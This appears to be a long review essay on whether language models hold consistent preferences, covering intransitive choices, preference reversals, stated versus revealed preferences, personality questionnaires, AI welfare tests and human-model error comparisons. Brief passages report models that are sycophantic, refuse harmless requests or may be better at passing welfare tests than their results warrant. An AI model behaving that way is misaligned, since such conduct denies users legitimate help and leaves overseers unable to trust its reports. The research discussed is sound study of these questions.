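The test also assumes equal noise for every option. If A and B are easy to judge but a model's impression of C varies widely, the model might choose A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63%, and A over C 75%. That is a shortfall of 0.17, even though each option has a fixed score on one scale. Unequal bell-shaped noise can't produce a cycle like GPT-OSS's, but the test averages shortfalls from cycles together with shortfalls like this one.

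The researchers' explanation is that a model switches between several consistent orderings. They fitted a mixture in which the model first draws an ordering at random, then either chooses by that ordering's scores, with some noise, or picks either option with equal probability. To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, they hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single scale in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

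A mixture doesn't explain all the failures, though. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used only one ordering, even though the data had failed the test for a single scale. One of the eight was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the largest excesses, 0.077.

Chawla and colleagues call a model a "parliament of thoughts" because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values. This explanation seems natural for the moral dilemmas but not for the factual tasks. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. The researchers describe this as structured confusion about particular items. They acknowledge that no evidence outside the choices yet confirms that the fitted orderings exist inside the models.

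Fitting the same mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine gave three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law, and the third has a weight of 15%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering similar to the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The older Gemma 3 12B matched neither of the two main human orderings. The comparison shows which human views a model resembles, but not whether any one person has several orderings. The human answers came from many people, who may each have had only one, whereas a model's orderings all come from the same model.

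### Seven moral principles in sixty sets

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used a separate prompt for each comparison. They showed five models two short descriptions, each violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was morally worse. There were seven principles, including loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs. Each model compared these pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The models answered "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probability of each answer directly instead of asking repeatedly.

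In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers for every pair fit a single ordering. Those answers all had at least 90% probability in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting one ordering and 6 meeting the stricter standard.

A result of 36 of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as partial and unstable structure. Seven options have 5,040 possible orderings, and the 21 pairwise choices among them have 2,097,152 possible sets of answers, so answers chosen by coin flip would fit an ordering about 0.24% of the time.

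When the researchers reversed the order of the options in each pair, the ranking or the set of intransitive triples changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and sixth out of seven in the other. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity, DeepSeek at one, and the other three models at none. So the position bias that Buchanan and Foster consider harmless when models choose between portfolios matters a great deal in moral dilemmas. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of presentation, but this study didn't compare the size of the two effects.

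Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with a mixture of orderings. A set can fail this test even if its majority choices fit a single ordering. For example, if a model is certain that A is worse than B and that B is worse than C, but gives A and C equal odds, the triangle inequality gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. The test is also stricter than the one Regenwetter and colleagues used for people, which counted only violations too large to attribute to chance. Here the researchers read exact probabilities, so sampling error couldn't explain even a small violation.

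These papers use the term "random utility model" in different senses, an inconsistency that Birnbaum complained about in 2011. Chawla and colleagues use it to mean fixed scores on one scale plus independent, equally large noise. Wasson and colleagues use it for any process that draws a complete ranking each time, which includes the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues propose as an alternative. Buchanan and Foster use it for the way a language model draws a token, which is mathematically the same as adding noise to the model's internal scores. Those scores can change from prompt to prompt, so this sense doesn't imply transitivity.

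| Study | Choices | Fit to one ordering or scale | Fit to a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky, reanalysed by Regenwetter and colleagues | Eight selected students, five gambles | 2 of 8 students, by majority | No significant violations |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | 107 sets of group data | – | 103 without a significant violation |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models, portfolios | 86% to 100% of triples transitive | – |
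| Chawla and colleagues | Seven models, four tasks | Rejected in nearly all cases | Predicted hidden choices at least as well as one scale in most cases |
| Wasson and colleagues, each set separately | Five models, moral violations | 36 of 60 sets | 13 of 60 sets |
| Wasson and colleagues, sets averaged | The same | 4 of 5 models | 4 of 5 models |

### What pooling hides

The last two rows of the table come from the same answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models each fitted a single ordering, and the four rankings were nearly identical. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, as they do for most people. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from its separate sets. Gemini's average was compatible with a mixture, although none of its 12 sets was.

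Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass. The average of several mixtures is also a mixture, so sets that pass separately also pass when averaged, and failures in different directions can cancel out. With majority choices, however, averaging can create a cycle out of consistent rankings, as it did for the professor.

Pooling may also help explain why the two studies disagree about mixtures. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test of a single scale for each prompt and order, but their mixture ignores which prompt or order produced an answer. Some of the fitted orderings may therefore be a model's responses to different prompts. Another possible explanation is reasoning. Wasson and colleagues turned it off in all five models and read only the first token, whereas several of Chawla's models reason before they answer, and a chain of thought that varies between runs could well lead to a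 different ordering. Fitting the mixture separately for each prompt and order, with reasoning on and off, would distinguish these explanations.

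## Studies that ask for the same preference in different ways

Someone whose choices never form a cycle may still contradict them when naming a price. For example, a traveller might always choose a quiet hotel over a central one but say that the central one is worth more money. This is a preference reversal, a change in which option ranks higher when a researcher asks for the same preference in a different way. Standard economic theory rules it out. If people consult one fixed set of preferences, choosing, pricing and rating should all give the same ranking. Economists call this requirement procedure invariance.

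### A likely small win and an unlikely large one

The best-known reversals involve a pair of bets. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats an example from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler:

- the likely bet is an 8/9 chance of winning $4
- the long shot is a 1/9 chance of winning $40

On average, the likely bet pays about $3.56 and the long shot about $4.44. In one experiment with this pair, 71% of people chose the likely bet but 67% put a higher price on the long shot, so at least 38% must have done both.

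Suppose one of them prefers the likely bet but says it is worth $3.50 to her and the long shot $5. A trader could sell her the long shot for $4.90, let her swap it for the likely bet, and then buy that from her for $3.60. She would agree to every step and end up with no bet and $1.30 less than she started with.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the first experiments on this in 1971. In the largest, 173 students chose between a likely bet and a long shot in each of several pairs, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 73% priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the likely bet. Only 17% ever did the opposite, choosing the long shot but pricing the likely bet higher. Carelessness is a poor explanation because it should produce errors in both directions.

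In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect didn't matter for economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including low stakes, confusion, and the earlier experimenters being psychologists, and designed an experiment to rule out as many as they could. One group received a flat fee, and the other played bets for real money. The experimenters drew a random offer for the bet, and the participant sold at that offer if it was at least as high as the price they had named. This rule encouraged honest prices because a false one could only lead to a bad trade.

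The effect persisted with real stakes, as participants reversed 70% of their choices of the likely bet, compared with 56% without real stakes. They made the opposite reversal after only 13% of their choices of the long shot with real stakes and 11% without.

A reversal could still be a cycle that includes a sum of money, like the cycles in Tversky's gambles. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also offering a sum between the two prices, such as $4 for the woman above. If her prices are right, she should prefer the long shot to $4, and $4 to the likely bet. If she takes the $4 instead of the long shot, her $5 price for it was too high. Most reversals came from overpriced long shots, and few from cycles. As *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) summarises the result, people give the size of the prize more weight when they name a price than when they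 choose.

### Constructed and discovered preferences

Slovic's explanation is that people often have no stored value for a bet and construct one when asked, so neither their choice nor their price is the true preference. How they construct it depends on the question. They may choose between bets by comparing the chances of winning, but price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little.

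Plott later proposed the opposite, the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people have underlying preferences, but their first answers in an unfamiliar task are partly guesses. They need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their answers reflect those preferences.

The third explanation concerns only the response scale. Answering in dollars gives extra weight to the prize because the question also states the prize in dollars. This explanation is compatible with either view of where preferences come from, but it makes a more specific prediction.

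| Explanation | What practice should do | What incentives should do |
|---|---|---|
| People construct preferences when asked | May make answers agree, but the answers they settle on depend on how they practised and where they started | Little, since people apply the same method with more care |
| People discover preferences through experience | Reversals fade, and people settle on the same answers wherever they started | Help, if people also get feedback |
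| The response scale affects the answer | Little, as long as people still answer in dollars | Little; changing the unit of the answer or the prize should help more |

Grether and Plott's participants had real money at stake, so the result counts against the idea that people just weren't trying. It is weaker evidence against discovered preferences, because the participants had almost no practice. Chu and Chu (1990) traded against people's reversals, much like the trader above, and people soon stopped reversing. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals also became rarer over repeated auctions.

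Both results fit Plott's view, but people can become consistent without discovering anything. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered far more for the same goods, although nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Their prices were sensible relative to each other, but the overall level depended on an arbitrary number. To support Plott, a study needs to show both that reversals fade and that people with different starting points arrive at the same valuations.

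Recent evidence on delayed payments counts against the scale explanation. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to choose smaller, earlier payments over larger, later ones but to value the later ones more highly, the same pattern as with bets. The paper attributes both patterns to how hard it is to compare two particular options. Comparing a bet with a sure sum may be harder than comparing it with another bet. A change to the task based on this idea eliminated the reversals for payments. This suggests that people may have fairly stable preferences that some questions measure badly, a view somewhere between Slovic's and Plott's.

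Conversations don't change a language model's weights, so ordinary use gives it no practice in Plott's sense. It could discover a preference only during training or within a single conversation.

### Asking a model for prices in two ways

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran an experiment similar to the betting experiments on six models. They gave each model a description of what a person wants from a flight, apartment or hotel, then asked for dollar amounts in two ways. The first amount is the most that person would pay for one item. The second is how much the price of the second of two items would have to change to make the person indifferent between them, given both listed prices. The second answer implies a choice, since a positive amount means that the second offer is better, but both answers are amounts of money, so the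 study doesn't compare choice with pricing. The preferences are also those of the person described, not the model's.

Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $250 for room X, listed at $200, and up to $330 for room Y, listed at $260. X then leaves the person $50 better off and Y $70. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should answer that Y could cost $20 more and still be as good as X. If it answers that Y would have to be $15 cheaper to match X, its valuations favour Y but its direct comparison favours X.

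Their valuation test makes this comparison, while their path test uses only the second kind of question. If the model puts a third room, Z, $12 ahead of X, and Y $8 ahead of Z, it should put Y $20 ahead of X. The researchers asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and compared the averages, so random variation between answers doesn't count as inconsistency.

| Model | Failed path test | Failed valuation test | Clear reversals in valuation test | Average error for hotels, as a share of price |
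|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 44.9% |

A failure here means the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. The last column shows how far each model's answers were from the single set of values that best fit them. Qwen has the fewest failures but the largest error, probably because its answers varied so much that the tests could detect only big discrepancies. Claude Opus 4.8 shows the reverse. The failure rates are therefore a bad way to rank the models.

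Errors for flights and apartments were much smaller, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the price. The smaller errors for flights don't show that models understand flights better than hotels, because the flight values could be adjusted to fit inconsistent answers far more easily. For each description of a person, the researchers fitted 19 flight values to the answers to 38 questions, but only three hotel values to the answers to 23.

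Some of the failures may also be reasonable. A traveller with a budget of $300 would pay at most $300 for either of two good rooms, but could still much prefer one of them. A model answering for this traveller could give two answers that disagree without making a mistake. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption leaves out budget limits. They also tested no people, so it isn't known whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for. We can't compare the reversal rates with the 56% and 70% that Grether and Plott found, because the classic bets are chosen to provoke reversals.

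The study does establish that the models' rankings are more stable than the amounts behind them. Most pairs failed the valuation test, but at most one in eight clearly reversed. The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied showed the same pattern, but the effect of adding a third, worse portfolio varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B's average score on their index corresponds to the third portfolio changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's corresponds to a change of only about 17%.

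Buchanan and Foster had their models answer with a single token and no reasoning, so they describe the result as the default preference a model has before it deliberates. These defaults differ enough between models to change which portfolio they would choose. If one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%, the fitted formulas predict that Qwen3-8B would choose the riskier one and Ministral 3 8B the safer one. The single-token answers don't show whether either model would make the same choice after reasoning.

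### Stated principles and concrete cases

A model can also state a preference as a general principle and reveal it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the two using 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and a set of concrete choices for each question. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. They measured the gap as

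deviation = |share of concrete choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

A model that endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases but follows it in only six cases out of ten has a deviation of 0.4. Deviation averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. GPT-4.1 deviated more on questions about returning favours (0.617 against 0.288), and Gemini deviated more on moral dilemmas (0.423 against 0.241). On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had the maximum deviation of 1, because it always endorsed one principle and always chose according to the other.

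Gu and colleagues suggest that the model infers from a concrete case which of several competing principles applies, and that a small change in the case can change the inference. This is plausible, but several of their questions don't measure a contradiction. They ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then describe a car swerving into two people to save five. Someone can accept the first and refuse the second. They also ask whether people value looks over money in a partner, then tell the model that it is Peter and has to pick a date, but Peter's choice can differ from what people generally value. In the example about jobs, the model has to choose "she" or "he", so only a difference between its answers for the nurse and the engineer would show a stereotype. The averages therefore probably overstate how often these models act against what they say.

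The researchers started a new conversation for every question because models that can see their earlier answers tend to stay consistent with them. Work on personality questionnaires shows how much seeing earlier answers affects later ones.

### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five, a set of broad traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Language models give orderly answers to Big Five questionnaires, but *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that these answers were poor predictors of what the models did in behavioural tasks.

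This might only mean that human traits are poorly suited to describing models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 new questionnaire items about behaviours models are known for, such as agreeing too readily with users or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were consistent but mostly did not match their behaviour, whether it was assessed by people, other models or automatic measures. The one exception was verbosity, as models that described themselves as long-winded were in fact long-winded.

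Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), most of whom had also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, offered a different explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that even in people, broad traits predict specific actions weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a particular action in a particular situation predict much better, with correlations of about 0.47. So they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game, rather than whether it was generally cautious.

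The study tested 11 models on four tasks. A card game measured risk-taking. Another task measured whether a model gave in to a majority, which the paper calls sycophancy. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence held up when the model could revise it, and the last task measured stereotyped word associations. The models were not told to act as they had said they would.

| Task | Report against behaviour, same conversation | Report against behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up against behaviour in the other |
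|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour on the first three tasks at 0.40 on average, close to the human figure. The correlation for the Big Five was no higher than 0.07. Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

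The last column suggests why agreement collapsed for sycophancy. The models described themselves similarly in both set-ups, but answering the questionnaire changed how they then behaved. At settings where Qwen 235B gave in more after answering the questions, it gave in less without them. Kocielnik and colleagues also report that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Much of the agreement within a conversation may therefore come from the questionnaire influencing the behaviour rather than from the model knowing how it would behave.

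I would be careful with the phrase "human-level" here. The human figure compares different people and measures whether those who intend to do something more strongly are more likely to do it. The model figure compares one model with itself under 54 settings, which differ in things like the random seed, the system prompt (the hidden instructions that open a conversation) and the policy the questions describe. If a model always says it will play cautiously and always does, its report is accurate, but the correlation would be close to zero or impossible to calculate because nothing varies. A collapse in the correlation across conversations therefore shows that changes in the report don't track changes in behaviour, but not that the report is false.

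The average of 0.40 also excludes the implicit bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a negative correlation on that task because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But explicit and implicit attitudes in people usually have a weak positive correlation. The correlation on this task was −0.59, which makes a model's stated intention to avoid stereotypes a warning sign of implicit bias.

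Giving models characters to play, using 30 different descriptions, made their self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next but did not restore the link between report and behaviour in any model. A company that gives its chatbot a bold or cautious personality may mostly be changing how the chatbot describes itself. By contrast, the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on thousands of example choices could report their attribute weights in a separate conversation, perhaps because training had given them strong preferences to report.

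### Preference tests for AI welfare

If satisfying a model's preferences might be good for the model, it matters more whether its stated and revealed preferences agree. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, assume that models might be capable of welfare and ask how to measure it. Any single measure is easy to dismiss, so they look for agreement between several.

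Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, 100 times for each of three wordings. When invited to "talk about anything you want", Claude Opus 4 most often wrote about liminal spaces, such as empty corridors. Consciousness wasn't among its ten most common themes for that wording, but it was among the top two for both wordings that asked what it would *most* like to discuss. They note that the wordings don't ask quite the same question. A person may also chat about one thing and name another as their favourite subject.

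The researchers then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively. After a tour, the model could enter any room. In some sessions, the researchers later charged it 20 coins to enter the interests room and 2 coins to enter the criticism room. In others, they paid it 2 coins to enter the interests room and 20 to enter the criticism room. Researchers use similar trade-offs with animals to find out how much an animal will give up for something it seems to want.

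Tagliabue and Dung report reliable correlations between what the models said they preferred and what they did, though the correlations were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. This is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the models had to act on the preference while other options were available. However, the model could see a record of its earlier actions within a session, and models tend to stick with what they have already said. A model that pursues coins may also just be treating them as the goal of the game.

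Their second experiment used a 42-item questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation and added irrelevant instructions, such as to put a flower emoji after every word or to dislike cats. These instructions generally changed the models' ratings, though not at random. The experiment covered only models that would answer, since most of the commercial models the researchers tried refused 80% to 100% of the time.

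Tagliabue and Dung argue that their measures are more likely to miss welfare than to find it where there is none. I'm less sure, because training a model to play one character consistently could make its words and choices agree whether or not it has any welfare. They accept a version of this problem by assuming that the models' choices reflect preferences rather than a tendency to please people.

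Anthropic tests its models' preferences before release. It had Claude Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, reports that how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed best predicted the models' choices. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any earlier model had, and was the first to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the assessment, reports that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences were harder to shift by nudging and correlated with readings of emotion concepts in its activations.

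So the choices depend on what the tasks contain, and a second kind of measurement partly agrees with them. Neither finding shows that Mythos Preview would rank the tasks in the same order if asked to price them or describe its ideal job. Anthropic has since released several newer models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the welfare assessment in the November 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, held "few surprises". *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on an earlier model, explains that reassuring results may be weak evidence because they depend on metrics and on answers to test questions, which the newer model seems better at getting right.

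### Does the preference belong to the model or to the prompt?

The strongest evidence for the view that preferences belong to the model is that researchers can train them in. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and the other towards 0.0045 on their scale. When they later gave the models pairs of new portfolios, with no instructions about risk, the choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 respectively. Both versions were given the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the difference. The training also almost eliminated the bias between identical portfolios. Behaviour in Kocielnik's implicit bias task also seems to come from the model, since it was almost identical whether or not a questionnaire came first.

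The other view is that a model has no preference until a prompt supplies the context for one, much as Slovic thinks people have no price for a bet until someone asks. This fits Gu and colleagues' explanation that a different case leads the model to apply a different principle. Kocielnik and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's apparent dispositions depend on context and may not persist from one conversation to another. On this view, "Claude prefers to discuss consciousness" is shorthand for what Claude writes when asked a certain question.

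In a sense, both are always true, because the weights and the prompt together determine the probability of every answer. It seems more useful to ask how many different prompts a preference persists across. Risk aversion in portfolio choices persists across quite a few, although its strength changes with the options offered. Sycophancy in Kocielnik's experiment disappears when a questionnaire is removed. An obvious next step would be to have a model with a trained level of risk aversion price the portfolios, because Buchanan and Foster tested the trained preference only through choices, the one format in which the training had rewarded it.

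## How to test whether two similar errors have the same cause

A person may choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and a language model may value one hotel room more highly but favour the other when it compares them directly. These errors look alike, but different processes could produce them. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that take different steps but always give the same result. A programmer who saw only the output couldn't tell which method had produced it, but could find out by timing them on a list that is already in order, because simple versions of Quicksort become very slow on such a list and Mergesort doesn't. Researchers who want to know whether two errors have the same cause similarly need to look for a way in which the two processes would differ.

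### What "the same mechanism" can mean

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any system that processes information at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both people and language models. One of its examples is flight, where the same aerodynamics applies to all birds, but some species flap and others soar.

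| Marr's level | In flight | In explaining a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: the task | Staying in the air | Giving a reason that a listener will accept |
| Algorithmic: the procedure | Flapping or soaring | Recalling what caused the choice, or guessing what usually causes such choices |
| Implementation: the physical machinery | Muscles and feathers | Neurons or computer chips |

A test for a shared cause should compare the procedures that people and models use. Their machinery differs, and sharing a task is weak evidence of a shared cause, since an abacus and a calculator share one too. For example, a shopper who attributes a choice to the fabric and a model that attributes a choice to an answer's content might both be guessing what usually causes such choices.

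The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also take the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's behaviour on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits their choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it probably doesn't use the instructions as people do. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too strict for comparing brains with computers, and would instead compare broader features of the process, such as whether a system makes attempts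 and revises them.

Others doubt that behaviour can reveal much about procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses objections from Resnik, who accepts that models and people may behave alike but says that someone still has to connect this similarity to a procedure a brain could carry out. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that matching behaviour can make two systems look more alike than they are, and recommends checking whether a model's activations correspond to the human process that a theory describes.

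### The case for and against taking the parallels seriously

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) respond to two common reasons for dismissing humanlike behaviour in models. The first is that the behaviour is brittle, since small changes to a question can make a model fail. They reply that people fail in odd ways too. Many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", without noticing that it should be Noah. Early language models often did the same. We don't conclude that these people can't understand questions, so a similar failure isn't enough to show that models can't.

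The second reason is that training on text explains the behaviour without any mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues don't consider this decisive either, although they don't claim that models work like human minds internally. But a model's training history matters more when the question is whether two errors share a cause, because a model trained on accounts of thousands of people making an error can repeat it without the process that caused it in people.

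Models also fall well short of matching people overall. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. In the text experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Larger and newer models matched people more closely.

Much of the disagreement is about what a model has to learn to reproduce a human error. It could memorise examples, or learn a rule of thumb or something like the procedure humans use. All three could give the same answers on familiar questions.

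### Comparing errors question by question

Two subjects who share a procedure should tend to get the same questions wrong. Geirhos and colleagues measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two subjects are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the expected agreement is 68%.

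- If the observed agreement is 0.70, κ is 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 0.06. They share five of their 20 errors, one more than chance would produce.
- If it is 0.92, κ is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. They share 16 of their 20 errors.

Their accuracy is the same in both cases, so comparing scores alone would miss the difference. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if one of two equally accurate subjects copied some of its answers from the other and answered the rest independently, κ would equal the share it copied. For example, κ would be 0.75 if the model copied three quarters of the person's answers.

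Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition networks, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. A standard network paired with a person averaged 0.068, and a network modelled on the brain's visual system was no closer to people, at 0.066. The figure for pairs of people is an important reference point because people presumably recognise objects in much the same way, but their κ is still far below 1 because their responses are noisy and they differ from each other.

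The measure is hard to use when one subject is much more accurate. A person who is right 71% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time must disagree on at least 19% of questions. Their expected agreement is 0.668, so κ can't exceed (0.81 − 0.668) / 0.332 ≈ 0.43, even if the person also misses every question the model misses. Estimating κ precisely also takes many questions. According to Klein and colleagues, the uncertainty can span about 0.2 even with 400 questions, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. They confirmed that gap in a reanalysis but found that many reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

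The best evidence for shared errors in language models comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. For example, soup is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the subject has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People were right 71% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time. The model that resembled people most, Gemma 4 12B, was right only 61% of the time, but its results across 22 types of question correlated with people's at 0.89.

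A correlation across question types could just mean that some types are harder for everyone, so Studdiford and Lupyan also varied single words that shouldn't matter. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Gemma's answers to such variants correlated with people's at 0.40. General difficulty seems unlikely to explain why stew was so much harder than coffee, so this correlation, though weaker, is better evidence of a common cause.

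Shared errors can also come from the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes confidently chose the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason, along with shared training data and shared misconceptions. Preferences have no right answer, so researchers would have to calculate κ from the choices, for example by checking whether each subject's choice changes when the options swap places.

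### Varying what should make the error worse

A theory about the cause of an error should predict when the error will grow or shrink. The most useful factor to vary is one that should affect the error under one proposed cause but not the other. For example, a system that learned by predicting text should do better when the right answer appears often in text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% when there were 29, presumably because "30" is more common in writing. People miscount too, but someone counting one letter at a time shouldn't find 29 so much harder than 30.

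Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov used this approach in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) to test a theory of human shopping. According to the theory, someone buying jam in an organic farm store thinks of it as a treat, so they pay more attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience store they do the opposite. The researchers gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, adding cues that made the purchase seem like a treat or a necessity. Every model chose the premium product more often with a treat cue, as the theory predicts people would.

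Sun and colleagues then varied price and quality separately in the ten models whose internal scores they could read. Under the theory, a treat cue should make a model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, close to the 25% expected if each change were equally likely to go either way. The models' choices moved in the human direction, but apparently not for the reason proposed in the theory. Sun and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so the comparison is with a theory and earlier studies of people.

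*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) includes a matched human experiment, in which 40 people repeatedly sorted words into living and nonliving things. They got faster with repetition, from 648 to 539 milliseconds, but gained less when the time gap between repetitions was longer. Post-trained models were also sensitive to this gap, while models before post-training were not. But repetition made performance worse in some post-trained models, which never happened in people. A study that varied only the gap could have missed this difference.

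One way to test the cause of a position effect is to vary memory load. If people favour early information because they have little capacity left for what follows, using up some of that capacity should strengthen the effect. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 175 people made estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. Some saw an anchor (a number that tends to pull estimates towards it) before the relevant information, and others saw it afterwards. The anchor's position mattered more when people were remembering six digits, and it mattered less for people with better working memory. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 reliably favoured early options, but the size of the bias varied at least fivefold between differently worded prompts. The human study did not vary wording, and the Gemma study did not vary memory load, so we can't yet tell from them whether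 the effects have the same cause.

### When effects match but errors don't

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with published human data on 13 classic psychological tasks. One task is to judge whether each letter in a series matches the letter two places earlier. People sometimes wrongly answer yes to "lures", letters that appeared recently but not two places earlier. Models also answered yes to lures more often than to other non-matching letters, so by the usual standard they showed the human effect. But they answered yes to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A person who makes errors mainly on lures has probably confused two positions, whereas many of these models barely distinguished matches from non-matches.

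The study also measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The measure, type-2 AUROC, is the chance that the subject was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence ratings give 0.5. People scored 0.714 and models 0.573. Sensitivity differs from overconfidence, since someone whose confidence is always 20 points too high can still have perfect sensitivity.

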